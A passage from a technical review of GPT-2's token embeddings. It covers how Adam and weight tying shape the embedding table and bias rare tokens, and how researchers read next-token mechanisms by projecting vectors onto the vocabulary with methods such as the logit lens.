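| Optimizer for the embeddings | Test loss | Length of centroid | Centroid's length relative to average embedding | Correlation of length with frequency | Match with human word similarity |
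|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 3.03 | 2.14 | 0.82 | −0.66 | 0.05 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 3.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Coupled Adam | 2.97 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

Only ordinary Adam produced a large shift in the centroid. Because the weights were tied, gradients from the input side also reached the embedding table and could have moved the centroid, but they barely moved it under gradient descent. Adam's scaling therefore caused nearly all of the shift in these runs.

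The shift in the retrained models differs in size from the one in OpenAI's model. In GPT-2-small, the centroid is about 0.53 times as long as an average embedding. In the retrained models, this ratio grew with training, from 0.67 after 5 billion tokens to 0.82 after 20 billion. In larger models of a newer design, with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters and batches five times as large, it was 0.40 to 0.45. Adam can thus produce a shift as large as GPT-2's, but the size of the shift depends on other details of training. Coupled Adam left some shift in the larger models, with a ratio of up to 0.14. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspected that tied weights caused this remaining shift, but didn't test it.

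Under ordinary Adam, common tokens had shorter embeddings, as they do in GPT-2. With either alternative, they had longer ones, and the models predicted text at least as well. GPT-2's short vectors for common words may therefore reflect its optimizer more than how much information those words carry. This correlation between length and frequency isn't directly comparable with the −0.63 that Kamoda and colleagues found, because theirs uses ranks, while this one uses raw frequencies and depends heavily on the few most common tokens. It also uses lengths from the origin, so the common shift could account for part of the reversal.

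The gain in word similarity should be treated with the same caution, because Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk don't report a score for the ordinary table after subtracting its centroid. The improvement in loss is better supported in the small models, where the difference at 20 billion tokens was statistically significant. In the larger models, trained only once per setting, Coupled Adam's loss was slightly worse with less data and only 0.001 to 0.002 better with four times as much.

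### Rare tokens below their true frequency

Adam's scaling can also lower the probability of a particular rare token, which a common shift can't do. Kar worked this out for a model that learns one logit per token, ignores context, and is trained with RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging of gradients.

Suppose a token appears exactly once every 100 steps, and each step uses a batch of 1,000 tokens. Its true frequency is then 0.00001. In the 99 steps without the token, the gradient of its logit is p, the probability that the model gives it. In the remaining step, the gradient is p − 0.001. Plain gradient descent settles where the 100 gradients add up to zero. This happens when 100p = 0.001, so p equals the true frequency.

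RMSProp divides each gradient by √v, which jumps when the token appears and then shrinks, because v keeps only a fraction β₂ of its value at each step. With β₂ = 0.95, the last downward step before the token's next appearance is about 12 times as large as the first. On average, the downward steps are about 4.5 times as large as they would be if √v stayed at its peak. The single upward step isn't enlarged, because v jumps at the same moment. The steps therefore balance only when p is about 1/4.5, or 22%, of the true frequency.

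In general, if a token appears once every N steps, define κ = N(1 − β₂). For large N, the ratio of the token's probability to its true frequency approaches

κ / (2(exp(κ/2) − 1)).

Here κ = 100 × 0.05 = 5, which gives a ratio of 0.22. With β₂ = 0.999, κ is 0.1 and the ratio is 0.975. Changing the learning rate doesn't help, since it scales upward and downward steps equally.

Real tokens arrive at irregular intervals, which makes the bias worse because the downward push grows faster than the length of the gap. In a simulation with random arrivals, tokens with κ near 5 had an average log ratio of −3.55, which corresponds to about 3% of their true frequency instead of the predicted 22%.

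Kar then trained a small language model on text generated by a known random process. Half of the model's 4,096 vocabulary entries never occurred in the text, and the model had separate input and output embedding tables.

| Optimizer | Rare tokens: mean log of probability over frequency | Mean logit | Unseen tokens: mean log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | −0.22 | 0.00 | −13.5 |
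| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | −2.72 | −46.83 | −27.4 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | −0.06 | −8.45 | −21.7 |
| Coupled Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | −0.18 | 0.00 | −13.2 |

Training with Adam typically gave rare tokens a probability of about 7% of their true frequency when β₂ = 0.95, and about 94% when β₂ = 0.999. Gradient descent has no such bias in theory. Its deviation from the true frequency reflects unfinished training, so differences of that size mean little.

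GPT-2's large batches make the bias less likely for most of its vocabulary. Each batch held 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 524,000 tokens. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-2's β₂. With GPT-3's value of 0.95, κ would exceed 1 only for tokens rarer than about one in 10 million, and with 0.999, only for those rarer than about one in 520 million. In either case, the bias would be strongest for leftovers and odd strings.

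### Why unseen tokens keep moving

Adam with β₂ = 0.999 gave ordinary rare tokens almost the right probability, but it still pushed the probabilities of tokens that never occur thousands of times lower than gradient descent did. Under gradient descent, the steps for an unseen token shrink as its probability falls, as they did for C and D in the earlier example. Under Adam, √v falls along with the gradient, so the steps stay about the same size until √v is no larger than ε.

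This suggests an explanation for the tight clump of unseen tokens in GPT-2-small. Their gradients differ mostly in scale, which Adam removes, so the tokens should take nearly identical steps. Identical steps alone would preserve the random differences between their starting values. Suppose, however, that training also used weight decay, with strength λ, and that every unseen embedding e follows

e ← (1 − ηλ) e − η s,

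where s is the same for all of them. The differences between embeddings then shrink toward zero, while each embedding approaches −s/λ. Weight decay combined with a steady push thus produces a tight clump away from the origin. This is a conjecture, since OpenAI hasn't said whether it applied weight decay to GPT-2's embedding table. It also doesn't explain why the clump is near the centroid in GPT-2-small and far from it in GPT-2-xl.

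### Subtracting the centroid during training

Stollenwerk and colleagues removed the common shift more directly, by subtracting the centroid from the output embeddings after every training step. When the input and output embeddings are in separate tables, this doesn't change the model's other parameters, its gradients or the spread of its logits. It also doesn't change the distances between embeddings, so a tight group of rare tokens stays tight. Kar points out that it doesn't correct the bias against rare tokens either. Coupled Adam does more because it changes how far token embeddings move relative to one another.

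Centring was meant to keep training stable. Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates, and averaged how far the loss at each rate exceeded the loss at the best one. For the largest model with separate tables, centring lowered this average from 0.412 to 0.061. Centring would have made no difference in exact arithmetic, so the benefit must come from smaller rounding errors. With tied weights, where centring also changes the model's inputs, the average fell from 0.330 to 0.066.

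### Which side shapes a shared table

An unseen token in a tied table gets gradients only from the output side, as Nanda pointed out in 2023, but other tokens get them from both sides. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues examined which side affects the table more. They compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one with tied weights and one with separate tables. Two training runs can store the same information along different directions, so they first fitted a linear map from one table to the other. They then averaged the cosine similarity between matching tokens' embeddings.

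| Tables compared | Average cosine after the linear map |
|---|---|
| Untied output and tied | 0.719 |
| Untied input and tied | 0.525 |
| Untied input and untied output | 0.574 |

The tied table resembles an output table more than an input table. GPT-Neo, which is tied, and Pythia, which is untied, had the same training data and showed a smaller difference, 0.637 against 0.507. The two OLMo models trained on different versions of their dataset, but that can't easily explain why the tied table is closer to one of the untied model's tables than to the other.

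Lopardo and colleagues also trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the gradients the shared table received from the input and output sides. During the first 1,000 steps, the output side contributed about 70% of the total gradient size. To test whether this imbalance shapes the table, they trained another model with the input-side gradients multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, the table's similarity to the untied input table had risen only from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the untied output table had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369.

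Both changes are in the expected direction, and Lopardo and colleagues treat them as causal evidence. But the gap between the two similarities shrank by only an eighth, and each figure comes from a single run. If the ratio of output to input gradients was originally 70 to 30, multiplying the input gradients by five would have made it 70 to 150, yet the table still resembled an output table more than an input table. The relative size of the gradients therefore seems to explain only a small part of the resemblance.

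The comparison may also understate the influence of the input side, because the untied input table was still close to its random starting values at that stage. Input-side training could not make the tied table resemble another run's random values.

Tying may also make the first layers' work harder. The tuned lens is trained to translate each layer's intermediate state into a prediction of the next token. At the input to OLMo-1B's first layer, the KL divergence between this prediction and the model's final one was about 9.2 bits with tied weights and 7.0 bits with separate tables. The gap was wider between GPT-Neo, which has tied weights (about 17 bits), and Pythia, which has separate tables (about 7). In both pairs the gap narrowed in later layers, and Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that those layers may make up for the poorer start.

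Weight tying doesn't explain every pattern in an embedding table. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, looked up the nearest neighbours of words in six recent models, some tied and some untied. In both kinds, the neighbours of "run" were mostly the same word with a capital letter, a leading space or a punctuation mark. The similarity between " is" and "is" in GPT-2 therefore probably doesn't depend on tied weights. That similarity accounts for some of the failed self-matches in the 2021 survey.

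### Length rises and then falls with frequency

Lopardo and colleagues also plotted the length of each embedding against its token's frequency in English text, using OLMo-1B models after 10,000 training steps. In the tied table and the untied output table, length increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then decreased. In the untied input table, most lengths were still between 0.8 and 1.0, near their starting values. The rise and fall therefore seem to come from using the embeddings for output.

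If GPT-2-small's embedding lengths also peak at an intermediate token frequency, that would explain why its rarer tokens tend to have longer embeddings while the clump of unseen tokens has short ones. The peak need not be at 10,000 occurrences, since that number depends on how much text is counted. A plot of GPT-2-small's embedding lengths against OpenWebText token counts, with the rarest tokens shown separately, would reveal whether there is such a peak.

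### Movement late in training

Rare tokens' embeddings also move more once training is under way. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked embeddings across copies of several models saved during training, leaving out the earliest stage. For each token, they measured the typical distance between its saved embeddings and their average. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with the logarithm of the token's frequency.

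Larger steps for rare tokens under Adam would have this effect, but Bernas and colleagues didn't vary the optimizer. They describe the movement as random variation around a settled position, but a steady drift in one direction would also produce large distances, and their measure doesn't distinguish the two. In EuroBERT, which learns to fill in missing words in several languages, the correlation was only −0.2 in one model size and 0.1 in another. Bernas and colleagues suggest that its different training task and more balanced mix of languages weakened the effect.

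How long a model trains also affects its embedding table. Shravan trained a model with GPT-2-small's architecture on 2.5 billion tokens, and the standard deviation of its embedding entries rose only from 0.020 to 0.026. This gives an average embedding length of about 0.7, compared with 3.96 in OpenAI's GPT-2-small. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's runs with ordinary Adam, the average length was about 1.6 after 5 billion tokens and 2.6 after 20 billion. Measurements from early in training, including the plot of length against frequency, may therefore describe a stage that GPT-2's table had long passed when OpenAI released it.

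## 2020–2026: Reading next-token mechanisms from the embeddings

To study how GPT-2 chooses the next token, researchers often take a vector from inside the model, such as an intermediate state or a neuron's weights, and list the tokens whose embeddings match it best. The simplest case is the direct path, in which an input embedding reaches the output table without passing through any layer. This path exists even in the full GPT-2 because each block adds its result to the state instead of replacing it.

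### Why the direct path can't represent word order

With tied weights, the direct path gives token j after token i the score Sᵢⱼ = eᵢ · eⱼ, which is the same in either order. The probabilities can differ because softmax divides exp(Sᵢⱼ) by a total that depends on the preceding token, Zᵢ = Σₖ exp(Sᵢₖ). For example, if exp(S) is 9 for the pair "New" and " York", and the totals are 10 for "New" and 900 for " York", then " York" has a 90% probability after "New", while "New" has only a 1% probability after " York".

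The zero-layer model still produces " York New" exactly as often as "New York" in a long text where it chooses each token from the one before. The share of token i in the text settles at Zᵢ / Σₖ Zₖ. Multiplying this by exp(Sᵢⱼ) / Zᵢ, the probability that j follows i, gives the share of the pair "i, j". Zᵢ cancels, leaving exp(Sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ Zₖ, which is the same for "j, i" because Sᵢⱼ = Sⱼᵢ. The 90% and the 1% differ only because " York" is 90 times as common as "New" in this text. An output bias doesn't help, since it changes the shares of both orders by the same factor.

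The final LayerNorm changes little here. Its gain multiplies matching coordinates, so the scores stay symmetric. It also divides by the spread of the input embedding, which breaks the symmetry, but mainly by scaling all the next-token scores for a given input token by the same factor. That factor differs little between tokens, because the lengths of GPT-2-small's embeddings typically vary by only about 11%.

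Separate input and output tables remove the restriction. If "New" and " York" have the input embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the output embeddings (0, −3) and (3, 0), then " York" after "New" scores 3, and "New" after " York" scores −3. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analysed a zero-layer model of this kind in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The best such a model can do is approximate the log probability of each token given the one before. They argue that in larger models the direct path fills in the pair statistics that the layers miss, such as "Obama" after "Barack". They therefore warn against expecting the output table to be the inverse of the input table.

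In GPT-2, the input token nearly always gets the largest score on the direct path. This self-match reflects similarity between embeddings and gives almost no information about which token comes next. GPT-2 needs its layers to represent token order. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick found an MLP neuron in GPT-2-small whose input weights resemble "baseball" and whose output weights resemble "player", which forms a one-way connection from the first word to the second.

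Attention can also compare ordered pairs, because it places a matrix M between the two embeddings, and eᵢ · Meⱼ generally differs from eⱼ · Meᵢ. Kamoda and colleagues computed these comparisons for the first layer of GPT-2-small. In head 7, " Korea" matches " North" best, and "iens" matches " sap" best, followed by "Al" (as in "sapiens" and "Aliens"). They then tested how well each head's scores separate pairs that occur in OpenWebText from pairs that don't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88, and head 1, in which tokens mostly match themselves, scored 0.40.

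### A pull toward repeating the input

Without the blocks, the direct path would make GPT-2 repeat its input token. With a gain of 1 everywhere, the final LayerNorm would rescale any state to a length of about 27.7. If the state held only a token embedding of average length, 3.96, that token's own logit would be about 110, against about 31 for an average token. The blocks weaken this effect just by adding to the state, because LayerNorm divides by the size of the whole sum. If they make the state 20 times as long as the embedding, the direct path's advantage for the input token falls from 79 points to about 4, which still multiplies its odds by about 50.

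Layers can also actively remove the input token. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which might let them delete what they detect. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found clearer evidence in OPT, a family of Meta models that also share one table for input and output. They looked for neurons that respond to one to five particular tokens and hardly ever to anything else, and found 5,351 in the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters. Over 80% of these neurons lower the scores of the tokens that activate them. For example, one responds to forms of "weather", lowers the scores of "weather" itself, and raises the scores of " patterns" and " conditions".

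The best-studied case in GPT-2-small is attention head 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0), which *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit is among the ten that the head lowers most when it attends to that token.

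McDougall and colleagues suggest three reasons why such heads form, and one is that they counteract the repetition caused by tied weights. The strongest examples they found were in GPT-2-small and Stanford's GPT models, all of which have tied weights. The tokens that the head suppresses least are mostly function words such as "of" and "the". These have short vectors, so their scores with themselves are small and there is little to suppress. But the same facts fit the other two explanations, that the heads curb overconfidence or careless copying, and similar heads also appear in models without tied weights, so the role of weight tying remains a plausible guess.

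Weight tying also complicates the evidence about what activates the head. McDougall and colleagues compared each token's output embedding, which represents it as a prediction, with the vector the head would receive for every possible token earlier in the text. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was the same token. But GPT-2 takes both tokens' embeddings from one table, so a head that merely matched similar vectors could produce this result too, and any test of this kind on GPT-2 needs a control for that. When they repeated the test with input-side vectors in both places, self-matching was much weaker, so the head does respond to predictions in particular.

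### What the first MLP does to the embedding

That comparison represented each earlier token by the output of GPT-2-small's first MLP rather than by its raw embedding. This output is computed from the token alone, with attention switched off, and McDougall and colleagues call it the "effective embedding". Earlier studies of GPT-2-small had found that later layers often depend more on it than on the raw embedding.

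McDougall and colleagues' main evidence comes from subtracting the original token embedding from the state after the first MLP had processed it and added its output. Over the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 OpenWebText documents, the average loss went from 3.047 to 3.044. The difference is too small to call an improvement, but removing the embedding did no harm, so the first block has evidently copied or recoded whatever later layers need.

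The deletion also suggests that the first MLP writes a new description of the token, large enough to make the original embedding unimportant. If the MLP instead cancelled the embedding by adding its negative, subtracting the original would leave that negative behind and probably hurt predictions.

Many weight-based analyses of GPT-2-small therefore start from the wrong vector if they use the raw table as the input to the middle layers. The effective embedding is better but incomplete. When McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of the head's input that lay along the effective embedding, the head's attention to important tokens typically fell by 0.09, from an average of 0.21. When they used a vector that also included the later layers' processing of the token, still without context, the drop was 0.06.

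These results limit what the raw self-match exceptions can explain, because a token that fails to match itself in the embedding table may still have a distinctive effective embedding. Nobody has reported whether the tight clump of unseen tokens stays together after the first MLP, although testing this would take one short run through the vocabulary.

### The logit lens

A blogger introduced the logit lens in 2020 to follow a prediction as it develops. The method takes the state after any block, applies the final LayerNorm and the output table, and treats the result as the model's prediction at that point. In GPT-2-xl, the early predictions were usually wrong but often sensible, and by the middle layers the final prediction was often among the top few.

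Before the first block, the lens returns the input token almost every time, which is the self-match again. Right after that block, the input token drops far down the ranking. This surprised the blogger, who had expected the input to fade gradually. The first MLP's recoding is a plausible explanation, at least if GPT-2-xl resembles GPT-2-small here.

The model still retains the information. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say" before the word "plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked it near the top only in the last few layers. The model must have kept the token in a form that the output table doesn't reveal.

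The logit lens assumes that intermediate states use the same directions as final ones. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this the main limitation of reading vectors with the vocabulary. The tuned lens relaxes this assumption. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which push a model toward performing a task when added to its state, and finds that the logit lens can fail to recover the answers these vectors promote. An unreadable list of tokens is therefore weak evidence that a vector has no effect.

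### From states to weights

The same dictionary can translate weights without running the model on any text. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this idea to nearly all of GPT-2's parameters. For a neuron with output weights w, they computed eⱼ · w for every token j and listed the highest-scoring tokens. For an attention matrix M, they computed eᵢ · Meⱼ for every pair of tokens and listed the highest-scoring pairs. One head in GPT-2-medium mostly links related place names, such as "Mumbai" and "Chennai".

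Dar and colleagues ran some tests that don't depend on whether a person finds a list meaningful. Two BERT models trained from different random starting points have unrelated coordinates, so their raw weights can't be meaningfully compared. After the researchers projected the weights onto the shared vocabulary, each layer in one model tended to match the same layer in the other, which is good evidence that the projections contain real information.

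The readable examples are less representative because Dar and colleagues chose the attention heads by hand and drew the MLP examples from neurons whose input and output lists shared at least 15% of their top 100 tokens. Only about 5% of neurons met that threshold.

Random vectors can also produce readable lists. In an informal test, a forum user drew random vectors and listed, for each, the ten GPT-2-large tokens whose embeddings had the highest cosine similarity to it. Most lists had no clear theme, but in perhaps one in five, many of the tokens had something in common, such as being present-tense verbs. One coherent list is therefore poor evidence unless it is clearer than the lists from random vectors.

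Later work applies the method more widely. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes applying it to features from sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's state into many simpler components. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports many neurons in GPT-2's late layers that make a related set of tokens, such as second-person pronouns or single digits, more or less likely. The neurons that make tokens less likely are usually in later layers than those that make them more likely.

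*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares what a neuron detects, given by its input weights, with what it writes, given by its output weights. One neuron activates when the direction for "review" is already present and strengthens it, while another weakens the direction for "again". This comparison doesn't involve the embedding table, so odd tokens can't distort it and can only affect the name that researchers give the neuron.

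### Why odd tokens crowd the lists

McCormick ran GPT-2-small on the sentence "The baseball player hit a home run" and looked up the tokens nearest to the vectors inside its attention heads. For "home", several heads in the first layer gave clear results. Head 0 produced "pitchers", "baseball" and "Cubs", and head 8 produced "mortgage" and "investors". But often the nearest tokens were all very common ones, or all very rare ones such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " RandomRedditor".

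The lists of Dar and colleagues contain similar out-of-place tokens. One GPT-2 head mostly pairs prepositions with words that follow them, such as "under" with "regime", but its top pairs include "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" with "ysc". A GPT-2 small head that links countries and cities also pairs "Brisbane", "Pitt" and "clinton" with "enegger". In Molina's ranking, the vector for "enegger" is among the five longest in that model, and a pair's score is proportional to the length of each of its vectors.

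The earlier calculation for random directions in GPT-J also shows how much a token's distance from the centroid matters here. The spread of a token's scores with random vectors is proportional to that distance, and the top score among ordinary tokens is usually about 4.2 standard deviations above average. The table gives how many of its own standard deviations above average each kind of token must be to reach that score.

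| Model | Token | Distance from centroid | Standard deviations needed, by dot product | Standard deviations needed, by centred cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | Average token | 3.39 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-2-small | "SPONSORED" | 5.57 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-2-small | Clump of unseen tokens | 1.53 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-2-xl | Average token | 1.84 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-2-xl | Group of unseen tokens | 3.33 | 2.3 | 4.2 |

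A normally distributed score is at least 4.2 standard deviations above average about once in 75,000 draws, at least 2.6 about once in 200, and at least 2.3 about once in 100. "SPONSORED" should therefore appear near the top of random lists hundreds of times as often as an average token, and just as often near the bottom. In GPT-2-xl, the unseen tokens point in nearly the same direction, so they would fill the top of the list together for about one random direction in 100, and the bottom for another one in 100. *LLM Basics*, a forum post about token geometry, reports that unused tokens also have very long vectors in the smallest OPT model, so the problem isn't confined to GPT-2.

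In GPT-2-small, the clump is too close to the centroid to reach the top when tokens are ranked by dot product with a random vector. It can reach the top when they are ranked by cosine, partly because of the shared mean. If the clump's deviation is at right angles to the centroid, its tokens have a cosine of about 0.81 with the centroid, compared with 0.53 for an average token. They will therefore rank highly for any vector that points roughly along the centroid, whatever else that vector represents. Rumbelow and Watkins ran into the same hubness when comparing tokens with each other rather than with internal vectors.

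### What each remedy discards

Researchers usually start by subtracting the centroid from every embedding. This doesn't change a ranking by dot product, because every token's score shifts by the same amount, but it helps when the search vector is itself built from embeddings. Dar and colleagues averaged the embeddings of words such as "cm", "kg" and "inches" to find neurons related to measurement, and got clearer results after removing the centroid. Otherwise, the average would consist largely of the part that all tokens share.

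For attention, centring can remove something real. Write the two embeddings as m + a and m + b. Their score is

(m + a) · M(m + b) = m · Mm + a · Mm + m · Mb + a · Mb.

Centring keeps only the last term. The third, m · Mb, is the attention that token b attracts regardless of the other token, and it may well depend on frequency. Kamoda and colleagues found that a similar term, which comes from the head's bias, follows frequency closely in one head. GPT-2 computes with all four terms, so a list based on the last term alone shows which tokens go together but not how much attention each receives.

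Cosine similarity removes the effect of embedding length, as does scaling every embedding to length 1. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compares four treatments of GPT-2-small's output embeddings: leaving them unchanged, centring them, scaling them to length 1, and centring them before scaling. The researchers chose the last. Scaling made uninterpretable tokens less prominent, and centring first preserved the relation between the embeddings and token probability.

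This choice works against long intruders such as "enegger", but it enlarges the short vectors in the clump. Suppose a vector has a centred cosine of 0.2 with the clump's direction. By the earlier estimate of the clump's tightness, all of the clump's roughly 60 tokens would have cosines very close to 0.2, while the highest cosine among unrelated tokens would typically be only 0.15. The top ten would then all be unseen tokens, and a long list might contain few others.

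Cosine similarity ignores vector length, which matters little at the model's input because the first LayerNorm nearly equalises the lengths of token embeddings before the attention layer. At the output, length helps determine the logits, so two tokens can have the same cosine with a final state but very different probabilities.

Including the final LayerNorm's gain makes an output list more accurate. LayerNorm's division changes only a vector's size, but its gain can also change the direction. Dar and colleagues left LayerNorm out when they projected weights, reasoning that normalisation doesn't change a vector's direction. They applied it when they projected hidden states, because it improved the results.

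The bias b belongs in the logit lens, since GPT-2 adds it to every final state. But it isn't part of any single neuron's contribution, and adding it to a neuron's weights would make the list favour common tokens for reasons unrelated to the neuron. The logit lens has a milder version of this problem. In GPT-2-small the bias strongly favours common tokens, so when the lens shows " the" after an early block, the guess may come from the bias rather than anything the block has computed.

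Filtering is the crudest remedy. For some lists, including several from GPT-2-small, Dar and colleagues kept only pairs in which both tokens occur in a collection of film reviews. This should remove strings like "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", but "enegger" survived, presumably because reviewers mention Arnold Schwarzenegger. McCormick instead hid any list whose tokens had an extreme total bias score, positive or negative. This also hides vectors that really represent commas or the word "the", and McCormick acknowledges that at least one hidden result was probably meaningful.

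### Noise, or a record of frequency?

There is a strong case for treating the odd tokens as noise when interpreting a vector. Their strings are accidents of the tokenizer, so finding "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" at the top of a head's list does not show that the head is about online shopping. Their effect on predictions is also usually tiny. If a neuron raises the logit of " TheNitrome" by 3 when its probability is one in a billion, the probability rises to only about 20 in a billion. Raising the logit of " the" by 1 takes it from 5% to about 12%. A list ranked by logit change puts " TheNitrome" first, although the change to " the" matters far more.

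The opposite view is that a list full of rare tokens shows something about frequency. GPT-2's output step uses directions that separate common tokens from rare ones, and Stolfo and colleagues identified neurons that work largely through these directions. Projecting such a neuron onto the vocabulary should put rare tokens at one end and common tokens at the other, so deleting the rare ones would hide the neuron's function.

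McCormick's results include a possible example from attention. In head 8 of layer 9, the vector that determines how much attention "baseball" receives had only extreme-bias tokens as neighbours, and these looked like garbage. But the other words' attention to "baseball" seemed meaningful, and what the head passed on was clearly related to baseball. The vector must carry information that can't be expressed in vocabulary tokens, though one sentence isn't enough to tell whether that information is about frequency.

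A strong direction in the embedding table is not, by itself, reliable evidence that the tokens along it were over-represented in training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* attributes some conspicuous clusters in the output table of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a Chinese open model, to over-represented tokens because the clusters lie along strong directions. In GPT-2-small, however, rare tokens tend to lie far along the strongest direction, so a direction's strength has to be checked against token counts before it can be used to infer anything about the training data.

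The two views are compatible if researchers separate the frequency part of a vector from the rest. They can fit a frequency direction, as Cho and colleagues did, report how much of the vector lies along it, and rank the tokens using the remainder. It also helps to check the bottom of the ranking as well as the top. Voita and colleagues did so and found neurons that suppress the tokens that trigger them, which they would have missed by checking only the top.

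Even when a head's top tokens share a clear topic, the list doesn't confirm that the head promotes those tokens in practice. After centring and normalising, *Projection Kernel* found a GPT-2-small head whose top tokens were mostly about politics. It then measured which tokens the heads promote on OpenWebText and found no meaningful pattern, perhaps because most of the text was unrelated to each head's topic. Testing whether that head promotes political words would require comparing the model's predictions with and without the head, on texts where political words are plausible next tokens.
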